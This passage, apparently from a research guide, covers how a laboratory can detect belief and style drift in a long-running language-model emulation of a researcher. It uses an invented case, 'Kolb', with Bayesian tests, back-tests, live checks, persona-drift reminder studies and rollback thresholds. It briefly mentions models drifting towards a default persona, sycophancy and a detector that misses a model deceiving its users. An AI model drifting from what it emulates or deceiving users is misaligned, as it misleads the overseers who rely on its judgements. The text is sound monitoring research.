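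New data probably explains the difference. In their study, He and colleagues mostly measured models reasoning about information they already had, and they acknowledge that they did not test responses to new external evidence. In the experiments by Akke and colleagues, the models received a few noisy results at every step. Akke and colleagues argue that models are "context-sticky", meaning they base decisions on the data in their input and have trouble reasoning beyond it. Prior knowledge did not prevent this, since the models overreacted even when they had the real chemical names. The models and tasks also differed between the studies, so data may not be the only cause.

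A research emulation might entrench its view during long periods of thinking between experiments and overreact when results arrive, and the two errors could cancel out in a total score. Augenblick and Rabin found a similar pattern in one of their datasets, where overreaction early in each series and underreaction later nearly balanced. The laboratory should therefore calculate separate scores for steps with and without new evidence.

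### Noise can make a rational agent look irrational

All these tests assume that the laboratory knows the emulation's beliefs exactly, but it has only noisy measurements of them. If each measurement has a random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the expected movement of every step, because a step is the difference between two measurements. On average, the errors don't change the measured fall in uncertainty between the start and the end.

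Noise in the answers is a serious problem for weekly checks. If each check uses a single answer with a standard deviation of 0.06, noise adds 2 × 0.0036, or 0.0072, to the measured movement at each step. Over 25 steps it adds 0.18, more than the total a rational agent starting at 0.80 should move before learning the correct answer. Averaging 20 answers at each check reduces the 0.18 to 0.009.

Noise also lowers the Martingale Score. If one measurement is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction in the regression. Noise therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made them too small. But it could explain a finding of overreaction, so Akke and colleagues had to remove the noise.

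Their correction uses the fact that an error in one measurement affects two steps in opposite directions. If it makes a belief look too high, it exaggerates the rise before and the fall after. A rational agent's true changes are uncorrelated, so any tendency for consecutive changes to have opposite signs gives an estimate of the noise:

2σ² ≈ average of −2 (change at step t)(change at step t − 1).

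They subtract this estimate from the excess movement of each step, or subtract nothing if it is negative. For the Martingale Score, they use the previous belief in place of the current one, because the previous belief's error doesn't appear in the change that the regression predicts.

The correction was checked on 300 simulations of a perfectly rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. It changed the agent's excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001 and its Martingale Score from −0.035 to 0.002. Without the correction, the agent would have appeared irrational on both tests.

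The correction can also remove real overreaction. An emulation that overreacts to one result and partly recovers after the next produces consecutive changes with opposite signs, as noise does. In the series of swings, the formula estimates noise at 0.14 per step, which is more than the excess of 0.09 per step, so it would attribute the whole pattern to noise even if the stated beliefs were the emulation's real views.

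Akke and colleagues had to estimate noise from the series itself. A lab that questions several side copies of the same state can measure the noise floor directly and subtract it. For the fixed-point test, it can use half the answers at each check to calculate the distance from the default opinion and the other half to calculate the change. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing on average.

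### Irrational does not mean unfaithful

An emulation can pass all of these tests and be nothing like Kolb. A copy that always stays at 0.80 has no movement and no reduction, so its excess is zero. An agent that ignores half of its evidence but weighs the rest properly also passes, as would an emulation that turned into the default persona early and then reasoned without error.

An emulation can also fail the tests because it faithfully imitates a researcher who would fail them. The table gives movement as a multiple of uncertainty reduction, where 1 is the rational value.

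| Whose beliefs | Movement ÷ reduction |
|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters on world events | 1.20 |
| An algorithm that predicts baseball games | 0.93 |
| A sports betting market | 1.05 |
| US survey respondents on the best wage offer they might get | 5.18 |

The forecasts come from 3,408 people who gave probabilities for 291 events between 2011 and 2014. They show 20% too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that measurement error could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of 0.13 for beliefs near 0.50, which they consider implausible.

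The wage figure comes from Brown and Chan, who used a nationally representative survey that questioned the same people up to three times, four months apart. Most respondents had jobs and weren't looking for another, so many may have given little thought to the question. Brown and Chan had to fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers before comparing surveys, although their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large excess.

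Neither group consisted of researchers judging their own field, and such researchers might differ in the opposite direction. After a replication, the psychologists in McDiarmid's study moved their beliefs only part of the way that Bayes' rule implied, and such underreaction produces too little movement. No single human figure applies generally enough to be the one an emulation of a scientist should match.

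It is better to compare the simulation's excess movement with the original researcher's own record, because excess movement seems to be a fairly stable personal trait. Among forecasters who made more forecasts than average, a person's excess in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with their excess in the second half. Across all forecasters the correlation was only 0.23, probably because many had made too few forecasts for their excess to be measured well.

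If Kolb has spent several years giving probabilities on a public forecasting site, the laboratory can calculate her ratio and compare it with the emulation's. Suppose hers is 1.25. An emulation at 1.25 matches her in this respect, one at 1.00 is more rational than she is, and one at 2.50 has a problem that her habits don't explain. Both ratios should come from similar kinds of questions, because the same person may overreact to a few striking results and underreact to a large body of data. Few researchers have such a forecasting record. Without one, a high ratio is a reason to check which beliefs moved and what the emulation had just read, but it can't establish drift.

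## Comparing the emulation with the real person

Statistical tests can show that the simulated Kolb's beliefs move oddly, but only the real Kolb can show whether hers would have moved the same way. The laboratory can compare an emulation with changes of mind she has already made (a *back-test*), or give her the evidence package and ask what she now thinks (a *live check*). The back-test covers more questions and takes little of her time, while the live check can cover the exact question in dispute.

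### Back-testing against past changes

The laboratory picks a date, say January 2024, and builds an emulation using only what Kolb had written by then. It gives this emulation the papers, results and arguments that she came across over the following year, asks it for new probabilities and compares them with hers. Her notes, emails and later citations show much of what she came across, but not what colleagues told her in conversation.

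If Kolb never wrote down a probability, two or three readers can estimate one from her writing at each date. No reader should see her writing from both dates, because someone who knows her later view may exaggerate the change. Asking Kolb to remember what she thought in 2024 is unreliable for the same reason.

The emulation's error means little on its own, because it is easy to be accurate about someone who hardly ever changes her mind. The laboratory should therefore compare it with the error of a forecast that she never changes:

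skill = 1 − (emulation's error / no-change error).

A perfect emulation has a skill of 1. An emulation that only matches the no-change forecast has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. Here is the calculation for five invented questions.

| Claim | Kolb before | Kolb after | Emulation after | No-change error | Emulation's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector will work on larger models | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
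| Models can learn to evade detectors | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Simple linear probes are good enough | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Planted deception is a fair test | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Results carry over between languages | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.16** | **0.10** |

The skill is 1 − 0.10/0.16, or about 0.38. A frozen copy, which would have a perfect consistency score, has a skill of 0.

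Five claims are far too few, because without the first one, both average errors are 0.10 and the skill falls to zero. The laboratory should use dozens of claims, including many on which Kolb did not change her mind. If it chose only her famous reversals, the no-change forecast would do badly, and an emulation that revised everything would look skilful.

As in the replay, the laboratory should also check whether the default persona would have done as well. It can take each of Kolb's old probabilities and change the odds by the same factor as the default persona changes its own odds after reading the evidence. If these forecasts have an average error of 0.11, compared with the emulation's 0.10, the emulation's skill relative to them is only 1 − 0.10/0.11, or 0.09. Nearly all of its success would then have come from reading evidence sensibly rather than from reading it as Kolb would.

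An emulation also couldn't reach a skill of 1, because Kolb's own answers vary. If she answers the same questions again a few weeks later and her answers differ by an average of 0.04, an emulation that matches her answers as closely as she does would have a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.16, or 0.75. The emulation's skill of 0.38 is about half of that.

### When the model has already read the answer

A back-test fails if the model was trained on what Kolb wrote later. The training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes her papers from 2025, so the model can repeat her new view whatever the evidence package contains. Even if her papers were missing, the data may show how opinion in the field changed, and her own change probably resembled it. The Google DeepMind team's retreat from sparse autoencoders would be a poor back-test of a current model because the team announced it publicly in March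 2025.

Telling the model to pretend that it is 2024 is not a reliable remedy. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their prompts gave the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events, and sometimes a wrong date or invented events. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, and for Gemma-4-31B-it it stayed between 0.784 and 0.788. The models usually recognised the date they were given, but some answers mentioned well-known events of the period, such as the Black Lives Matter protests. The experiment did not test for leaked answers, and steady accuracy may just mean that the date mattered little to these questions. Still, the results give no reason to think that a date in the prompt controls what a model draws on.

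The safest choice is a model whose training ended before Kolb changed her mind. The result then applies only to that model, because a newer one may simulate her better or worse. The laboratory can also use opinions she never published, such as forecasts in a private notebook.

If neither is possible, the laboratory can look for signs of a leak. It can ask the underlying model, with no persona, what Kolb concluded in her later papers. A correct answer suggests a leak, but a wrong one doesn't rule one out, because a model can be influenced by text that it cannot recite. A better check is to run the emulation without the evidence package. Suppose its probability for the first claim still falls from 0.80 to 0.55. It fell to 0.50 with the evidence, so 0.25 of that 0.30 drop was due to something other than the evidence. Some of that may be ordinary movement towards the default persona, so the laboratory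 should also try the reversed package, in which the experiments come out the other way. If the emulation still arrives at Kolb's real later view, it is probably remembering it.

A forward test avoids the problem because no model can have been trained on what Kolb has not yet written. The laboratory seals the emulation's predictions of how she will revise her views over the next six months, gives both of them the same papers as they appear, and then compares the results. The drawback is that the test takes six months.

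### How accurate simulations of individuals are

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of scoring a simulation against the person's own consistency. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The team put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. The participants completed surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later.

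The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers on the General Social Survey. The participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they retook the survey. *Normalized accuracy* divides the first figure by the second, which gives 0.85. Simulations given only demographic facts reached 0.71. A revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds survey answers to the interviews, raises the ratio to about 0.92.

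Two comparisons in the revised version would be useful for Kolb. The first shows whether a simulation is closer to the person or to the same model with no information about anybody. Simulations built from demographics agreed with this generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The second comparison is with a very simple forecast, which predicts the average choice for everyone. In economic games, where people divided or invested money, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as the simple forecast, which was off by 0.28.

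Normalized accuracy measures how well a simulation reproduces a person's answers at one time, not how well it predicts changes in those answers. A stored list of the participants' first answers, which is the no-change forecast, would match 81.25% of their answers two weeks later and get a perfect normalized score of 1.00.

Most later work has the same limit. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which has more than 500 survey answers per person, reach 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the participants' own consistency. It notes that such benchmarks mainly show how well twins predict held-out answers, which doesn't show how much future questioning of real people they could replace.

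Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German survey that has run for 41 years. They scored the twins on 183 held-out questions, and the best version reached an accuracy of 78.8%. High scores are easy to get on this measure because it gives partial credit. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, almost as high as the full twin. In their own study, twins did better with a person's raw past answers than with a written summary of them, which is a reason to give an emulation of Kolb her actual papers and notes.

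### Predicting how individuals change

A few studies have tested whether a model can predict one person's change of mind, and the results have been weak. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, 391 people rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statements again. Six models then simulated each person, starting from that person's real first rating. Their average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

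Whether the best model's error of 0.64 is good depends on how much people changed their ratings, and many did not change them at all. If the average change was 0.50, the no-change forecast would have an error of 0.50, and the best model's skill would be 1 − 0.64/0.50, or −0.28. The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, so they would do especially badly on questions where the real person did not change their rating.

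When the models had to guess a person's first rating, they could not predict the second one either, and descriptions of the person's demographics and personality did not reliably help. According to the study, errors may build up in long simulations because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong beliefs. An emulation working for months faces the same risk.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, simulated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had the chance to change their own. The 12 models' changes correlated only weakly with those of the real people. The models changed their ratings more overall, and 11 of the 12 followed the group more closely than people did. The models were open, many were small, and they were given only each person's demographics and personality. But a simulated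 Kolb that reads a hundred papers critical of her method might similarly give too much weight to their number.

Twins may also differ from their originals in which beliefs they hold firmly. One part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* investigated a lack of attitude change among twins. It found that people with more extreme attitudes changed less, while twins with more extreme attitudes changed more. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (most extreme), a person at 40 would change about 1.6 points less than a neutral person, and a twin at 40 about 2.4 points more than a neutral twin. If emulations of researchers behave this way, they will most readily give up the views their originals hold most firmly.

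In all three studies, members of the public answered questions about topics outside their work, usually in one sitting. Nobody seems to have published a back-test that compares an emulation's predictions of one researcher's revisions over months with a no-change forecast.

### Whether researchers' thinking carries over to new topics

The closest study of researchers is by Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. They then sorted each researcher's papers by topic, using the most recent topic as the test and the earlier topics as source material. The gap between the two was typically about two years.

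Gu and colleagues asked a model to work out how the researcher would tackle a problem from the newest topic, and varied what the model could see of the researcher's past. A second model, GPT-5-nano, rated each result from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the real paper and for how well it fitted the researcher's habits of thought. These are the results for GPT-5.1.

| What the model saw | Match with the real paper | Consistent starting assumptions | "Taboo avoidance" |
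|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.64 | 4.16 | 4.40 |
| Another researcher's history | 3.49 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
| The researcher's earlier topics | 3.62 | 4.26 | 4.42 |
| The researcher's other work on the newest topic | 3.72 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| The real answer, leaked | 3.99 | 4.64 | 4.61 |

Across the four main models, using the right researcher's history instead of someone else's improved the match with the real paper by 0.13 to 0.19 points. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models pick up individual cues. But all four models matched the real paper slightly better with no history than with the researcher's own earlier work. Much of the gain may therefore come from the wrong history making the match worse.

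Replacing another researcher's history with the leaked answer raises the score by 0.50 points, and replacing it with the right history raises the score by about a quarter of that. However, the score is slightly lower with the right history than with no history. One possible reason is contamination, since GPT-5.1 may have read many of the test papers in training and could recall how the problem was solved without knowing whose paper it was.

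The human raters, three senior doctoral students who judged 100 papers for each method, were harsher. When GPT-5.1 saw the researcher's earlier topics, they rated 51% of its answers as simple imitation of past work, 38% as a failed attempt at the researcher's way of thinking, 9% as unrelated to it and 2% as a successful transfer of it. The success rate for a large Qwen model was 0%. Showing the models other work on the newest topic raised the rates only to 4% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for Qwen. Agreement between the raters was moderate, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but success was rare.

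Training did not fix this. When Gu and colleagues trained one model on all the researchers together, its wording became more like the real papers', but most of its scores for habits of thought fell. A laboratory that judged its fine-tuned Kolb by her vocabulary could miss a similar decline in how well the model reproduced her thinking. Prompts that explained theories of how people think helped more, at least for one small model.

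One of the study's measures, *taboo avoidance*, can mistake a change of mind for drift. It rates whether the model avoids approaches that the researcher has criticized. Suppose Kolb dismissed linear probes as too crude in 2023, then saw them beat her own detector and built her 2025 paper around them. An emulation that correctly predicted this would score lower than one that still refused to use probes, because the measure assumes, as consistency scores do, that she would not have changed her mind. The measure can also reward vague plans. In the smaller Llama model, the joint training raised taboo avoidance while lowering every other score for habits of thought, perhaps because a vague plan contains no method that anyone has criticized.

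The benchmark tests whether a researcher's lasting habits carry over to a new topic. That is useful to know about Kolb's emulation, but back-testing her revisions requires her earlier and later views of the same claim and the evidence that appeared in between.

### Why sounding like the person is not enough

Another way to compare the two is to test whether people who know the researcher's work can tell the emulation's answers from hers. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did this with Daniel Dennett in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the team then collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones.

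Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of five 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the team had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did so 48% of the time. Some correct picks relied on cues unrelated to philosophy. In answers to questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model generally used surnames.

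The experts did worst on a question about whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have none because they are not autonomous agents. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, while 11 chose a model-generated answer that said some existing robots probably do have beliefs. Later discussion suggested that Dennett's answer had seemed at odds with his early work.

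The experts compared each answer with what they had read of Dennett's work. A test of recognisability therefore favours an emulation that repeats the person's published views, even after she has abandoned them. Experts on Kolb might well mistake a copy still at 0.80 for the real Kolb and reject a copy that had correctly lowered its figure when she did. The experts also judge each answer separately, so the test doesn't measure whether the emulation would revise its answer for the same reasons she would.

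Another weakness of the Dennett model was that it was trained on decades of his writing at once and did not represent him at any one point in his career. One of its answers referred to Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year, although it was published in 2003. An emulation needs to represent the person at a definite date before anyone can say how far its views have moved since.

### Asking the real researcher

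For the live check, the laboratory chooses perhaps ten claims and takes Kolb through these steps:

1. She gives a probability for each claim before reading anything.
2. She reads the evidence package and can ask for any raw result.
3. She gives new probabilities and writes down her reasons.
4. A few weeks later she answers again, still without having seen the emulation's views.
5. Only then does the laboratory show her what the emulation concluded.

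The ten claims should include some on which the emulation did not change. If it had lost confidence in all ten, Kolb might guess what the laboratory had found and adjust her answers.

The probabilities she gives before reading the package matter because she has also been working for six months, and that work may have changed her confidence. Suppose her own experiments had already lowered her confidence in the method from 0.80 to 0.70, and reading the package then lowered it to 0.48. The package would have divided her odds by about 2.5. Dividing the odds for her original 0.80 by the same factor gives a probability of 0.61, which is the right standard for an emulation that never saw her other experiments.

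In the invented case, Kolb still gives the method 0.80 before she reads the package. Afterwards she gives it 0.48, rather than the 0.55 that earlier examples assumed. Her estimate has fallen by 0.32, while the emulation's has fallen by 0.45, to 0.35. The difference of 0.13 is the best estimate of the emulation's drift. The fresh copies that read only the evidence ended at 0.50, close to her 0.48, so the emulation seems to have responded to the evidence much as she did before the long history lowered its estimate further.

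We can use her second round of answers to estimate how much of the 0.13 gap could be noise. If the differences between her two rounds have a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard deviation of a single answer is about 0.06/√2, or 0.042. The emulation's average over 20 answers adds very little error. The 0.13 gap is about three times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. The fresh copies' gap of 0.02 could easily be noise.

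Repeating the question measures how consistently Kolb judges the package, but not how much her view might have varied if she had lived through the six months. Letting her rerun one or two of the most important experiments, as with the fresh copies, would give her some of the experience that the package leaves out. The laboratory should also let her clarify her answers. Dennett later told Schwitzgebel and colleagues that he wished he had added a sentence to his reply about robots, because he does regard chess computers as agents of a very limited kind.

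### "I would have got there" or "you have persuaded me"

Suppose the laboratory had sent Kolb the emulation's final report and asked whether she agreed. She might have found it convincing and lowered her own probability to 0.40. The laboratory needs to know what she would have concluded without the report, and her agreement would not show that, because a well-argued report can persuade a reader of a view she would never have reached alone.

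Kolb may sincerely say that she would have reached the conclusion by herself, but people are poor judges of this once they know the answer. The probability she gave before seeing the report is better evidence than what she says afterwards.

However, she spent only a few days on evidence that the emulation studied for months, so she may have missed something she would have noticed with more time. To test for this, the laboratory can point her to the raw results the emulation relied on most, without saying what they mean, and ask her again before showing her the report. If she then drops to 0.40, she only needed to look in the right place, and the laboratory should use 0.40 as her view. If she stays at 0.48 and drops only after reading the report, its argument changed her mind.

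To see how easily an argument moves her, the laboratory can have another copy use the same evidence to write an equally polished report arguing for 0.60. It can show her this report and the original at different times, or give each to a different colleague who thinks much as she does. If the new report moves its reader as far towards 0.60 as the original moves its reader towards 0.35, they are responding to good writing.

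If the report contains a sound argument that Kolb had overlooked, she should accept it, and the laboratory has learned something about the method. But her agreement doesn't show that the emulation thinks as she does. It also makes her less useful as a standard, because her later answers will partly reflect what the emulation told her. If the laboratory plans more live checks on a claim, it should keep Kolb from reading the emulation's reports about that claim until the last check is over.

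## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

After the live check, the laboratory knows three things about each disputed view: whether fresh copies made the same change after reading only the evidence, whether the emulation moved closer to the default persona than the evidence explains, and whether Kolb reached the same view before anyone showed her the emulation's conclusion. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results.

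| Fresh copies make the same change? | Closer to the default persona than the evidence explains? | Kolb agrees? | Most likely reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | A change of mind | Accept the new view and record it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A change of mind, on evidence that Kolb weighs differently from the default persona | Accept the new view and record it |
| Yes | No | No | The emulation has never weighed this kind of evidence as Kolb does | Use Kolb's answer and improve the emulation |
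| Yes | Yes | No | Reading the evidence is enough to pull a copy towards the default persona | Use Kolb's answer, then replay in shorter portions |
| No | No | Yes | The emulation learned something that the evidence package left out | Accept for now, and let fresh copies repeat the main experiments |
| No | Yes | Yes | Drift that happened to end at Kolb's view | Keep the view, but roll back the emulation |
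| No | No | No | Drift with another cause, such as a persistent colleague | Find the cause in the log, remove it and roll back |
| No | Yes | No | Drift towards the default persona | Roll back, replay the evidence and review past decisions |

If fresh copies of the emulation make the change and Kolb doesn't, rolling back is pointless because a fresh copy would repeat the mistake. Kolb's agreement is not enough by itself to show a genuine change of mind, since the emulation may have reached her view by luck.

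If Kolb is unavailable, the laboratory cannot tell a change of mind from an error the emulation has had from the start. The best substitute for Kolb is the emulation's record in back-tests on similar claims.

### The verdict in Kolb's case

The fall from 0.80 to 0.35 belongs in two rows of the table. Fresh copies that read only the evidence ended at 0.50, and Kolb ended at 0.48, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is a change of mind.

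The remaining 0.15 is probably drift, because fresh copies without the history didn't show it, it brought the emulation closer to the default persona, and Kolb did not share it. If she also stayed at 0.48 after the laboratory pointed her to the raw results the emulation had relied on most, the emulation is unlikely to have noticed something she missed.

The laboratory should record about 0.50 as Kolb's view and review the decisions that would have been different at that figure. In month five, for instance, the emulation cancelled an expensive test on larger models because it thought the method had less than a 0.40 chance of working. The emulation would have run the test at 0.50, so the laboratory should reconsider it. The emulation also began looking for a second method, which would have been sensible at either figure. To find out when the gap appeared, the laboratory can give fresh copies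 the evidence up to the end of each month and compare their answers with the side copies' answers from that date. Decisions made before the gap appeared need no review.

The style and the new experimental method each need their own verdict. The change in style is drift, because the evidence-only copies still write as bluntly as Kolb, while the copies with the history write blandly and more like the underlying model.

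The laboratory should keep the new method because Kolb had a good reason to adopt it, even though the default persona would have chosen it too. The log records that Kolb's usual design gave results in month three that nobody could interpret. When the laboratory shows those results and the available designs to 20 fresh copies, 15 choose the new design, and so does Kolb.

It should then continue from fresh copies that have read the evidence and adopted the new method. Telling the current emulation to answer 0.50 would correct that one number but leave in place whatever had shifted it.

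### Most alarms may be false

Kolb's case concerns one belief that the laboratory already suspected of having drifted. Screening a whole list of beliefs is harder. Suppose that 20 of 200 tracked beliefs have drifted, and that a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not drifted | 18 | 162 | 180 |
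| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The test judges about 89% of the beliefs correctly, but more than half of its alarms are false. If only 2 beliefs had drifted, it would raise about 20 false alarms and one or two true ones.

A second test on the 34 flagged beliefs helps a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will flag about 13 drifted beliefs and 2 sound ones. It will also clear 3 drifted beliefs by mistake, which brings the total missed to 7, including the 4 the first test missed. In practice the errors will be partly related, since an ambiguously worded claim could mislead both tests. It makes sense to screen the whole list with the quick statistical tests and keep the replay and Kolb's time for whatever they flag.

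The laboratory can estimate the error rates by running the test on copies whose history it controls. Copies given unrelated work and no evidence show how often the test detects drift, and copies given only evidence show how often it wrongly flags learning as drift. Those rates and the share of beliefs flagged give a rough estimate of how many have drifted. Here the test detects 80% of drifted beliefs, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and flags 17% overall, so the estimated share that has drifted is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

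### How the stakes should move the threshold

Let p be the probability that the emulation has drifted, R the cost of resetting one that had really learned, and K the cost of keeping one that has drifted. Resetting has an expected cost of (1 − p)R and keeping has an expected cost of pK, so the laboratory should reset when

p > R / (R + K).

When one test flags a belief, the probability that the belief has drifted is 16/34, or 0.47. If keeping a drifted copy and resetting a learner are equally harmful, the threshold for resetting is 0.50, and the laboratory should investigate further before it resets anything. If keeping a drifted copy is three times as harmful, the threshold is 0.25 and one alarm is enough. If resetting a learner is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.80, and the laboratory should wait for a second test to flag the belief, which would raise the probability to 0.88.

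Resetting an emulation that has genuinely changed its mind wastes computing time and loses whatever it learned but didn't write down. The loss grows with the length of the run. The laboratory can reduce it by saving the current state before rolling back, then restoring that state if the verdict was wrong. An emulation that has drifted does more harm with every decision it makes, and its notes may later be mistaken for evidence.

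The threshold should be lower for an unexplained rise in confidence than for an unexplained fall. If the simulated Kolb becomes too pessimistic about her detector, the laboratory may abandon a useful method, but if she becomes too optimistic, somebody may rely on the detector and release a model that deceives its users.

High stakes also justify a more sensitive test. Suppose a looser setting catches 95% of drifted beliefs but wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. It would miss 1 drifted belief instead of the stricter setting's 4, but raise 54 false alarms instead of 18. Avoiding those 3 misses is worth the 36 extra false alarms if a miss does more than 12 times as much harm as looking into a false alarm.

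### Do reminders work?

The easiest way to correct drift is to remind the emulation who it is imitating. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested several kinds of reminder. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54.

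Some conversations included a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, and others repeated the whole persona description. These came either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its value at turn four. In a separate condition, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at turn four and wrote a correction for the specific differences. The average score started between 26 and 28 in every condition.

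| Intervention | When | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The message's content mattered much more than its timing. Waiting for drift before sending a message had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, possibly because the drift had to become large before it triggered one. It also didn't reduce the number of messages, which was typically three to five per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

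The effect also seems to be short-lived. The model saw each message for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 between two checks if the model saw the whole description again and fell by 5.19 if it did not, though the second figure includes the early decline before any intervention. When the student's symptoms were only moderate, the two-sentence reminder had no significant effect. A researcher's judgement is probably at least as subtle as moderate ADHD, so telling a model to remember that it is Kolb may achieve little.

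The 87% may be inflated. The model that wrote the corrections saw the same 18 questionnaire items that the judges used for scoring, so its corrections may have improved the score more than the portrayal.

### Do reminders also undo learning?

The experiment leaves this open, because the student had nothing to learn. A specific correction tells the model to close the gap between its present and earlier behaviour. Applied to Kolb's opinions, it would tell the emulation that it had become too sceptical of the method, whether or not the experiments had failed. The intervention that worked best against drift could therefore also be the best at undoing a change of mind. Shapira and colleagues saw something similar when instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

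The laboratory can test a reminder on the fresh copies from the replay before using it. A good reminder would bring the copies that received only the history, which fell from 0.80 to 0.70, back to 0.80. It would not move the copies that received only the evidence, which fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Raising them to 0.65 would undo half of what they had learned. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

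Until somebody does, a reminder should cover only what the evidence gives no reason to change. It can describe how Kolb writes, what she is trying to find out and which kinds of study she distrusts. Her opinions should be dated, as in "in January she gave the method a probability of 0.80", so that the emulation doesn't read them as instructions about what to think now.

### Going back to an earlier state

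The idea of resetting a simulated person to prevent drift is older than language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses software that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. The operator could save an emulation in its most productive state, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman describes this as a way to prevent "ideological drift", since each copy's values would have little time to diverge.

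Shulman's examples are armies, bureaucracies, police forces and teams that monitor treaties, and he warns that the same technique could maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Stable opinions may be an advantage in those jobs, but a researcher who went back to her January opinions every week would be useless.

Shulman's partial answer for work that requires learning is to take a new snapshot once the emulation has acquired the information it needs and make the copies from that. But if the emulation drifted while learning, every copy inherits the drift. The laboratory should therefore test a state before copying it. Building the new state from the first-day snapshot and the cleaned evidence package is safer still, although this loses some of the experience gained during the run.

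### Keeping runs short

The laboratory could also divide the work among many copies that each run for a day or a week. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an extreme form of this in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore hand part of a problem to a copy of himself, who can hand part of that to another copy, and so on.

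A commenter asked what such a system could do with ten levels, if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to more than a billion copies. Christiano guessed that the copies could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, but he acknowledged that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

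Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same objection at greater length in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Suppose that each copy knows only arithmetic and can master algebra by the end of its day. Yudkowsky doesn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus, unless they were carrying out steps that none of them understood. Christiano replies that people will eventually converge on good enough answers even if each has only a short time, and he would like to settle the matter by experiment. According to Yudkowsky, the one-day limit exists because the system could not get enough training examples if each person had to work for a month. Neither of them proposes it as a remedy for drift.

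For Kolb's emulation, short runs suit work that needs no new concepts, such as repeating an experiment or checking an analysis. They are poorly suited to developing a new method, because Kolb would need to think about the same problem for weeks. They also don't remove drift completely. Short-lived copies have to leave notes for each other, and a copy with a persuasive but mistaken idea can pass it on. Averaging over several copies removes errors that occur by chance but not those that all the copies tend to make. Even a week may be too long. In the reminder experiment, the student lost 20 points without reminders, roughly 8 of them by turn eight.

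### Parallel copies and the original

Running several copies side by side is more useful for measuring drift than for preventing it. If four copies end near 0.50 and a fifth ends at 0.10, the laboratory should distrust the fifth. If all five end near 0.35, they may all have drifted the same way.

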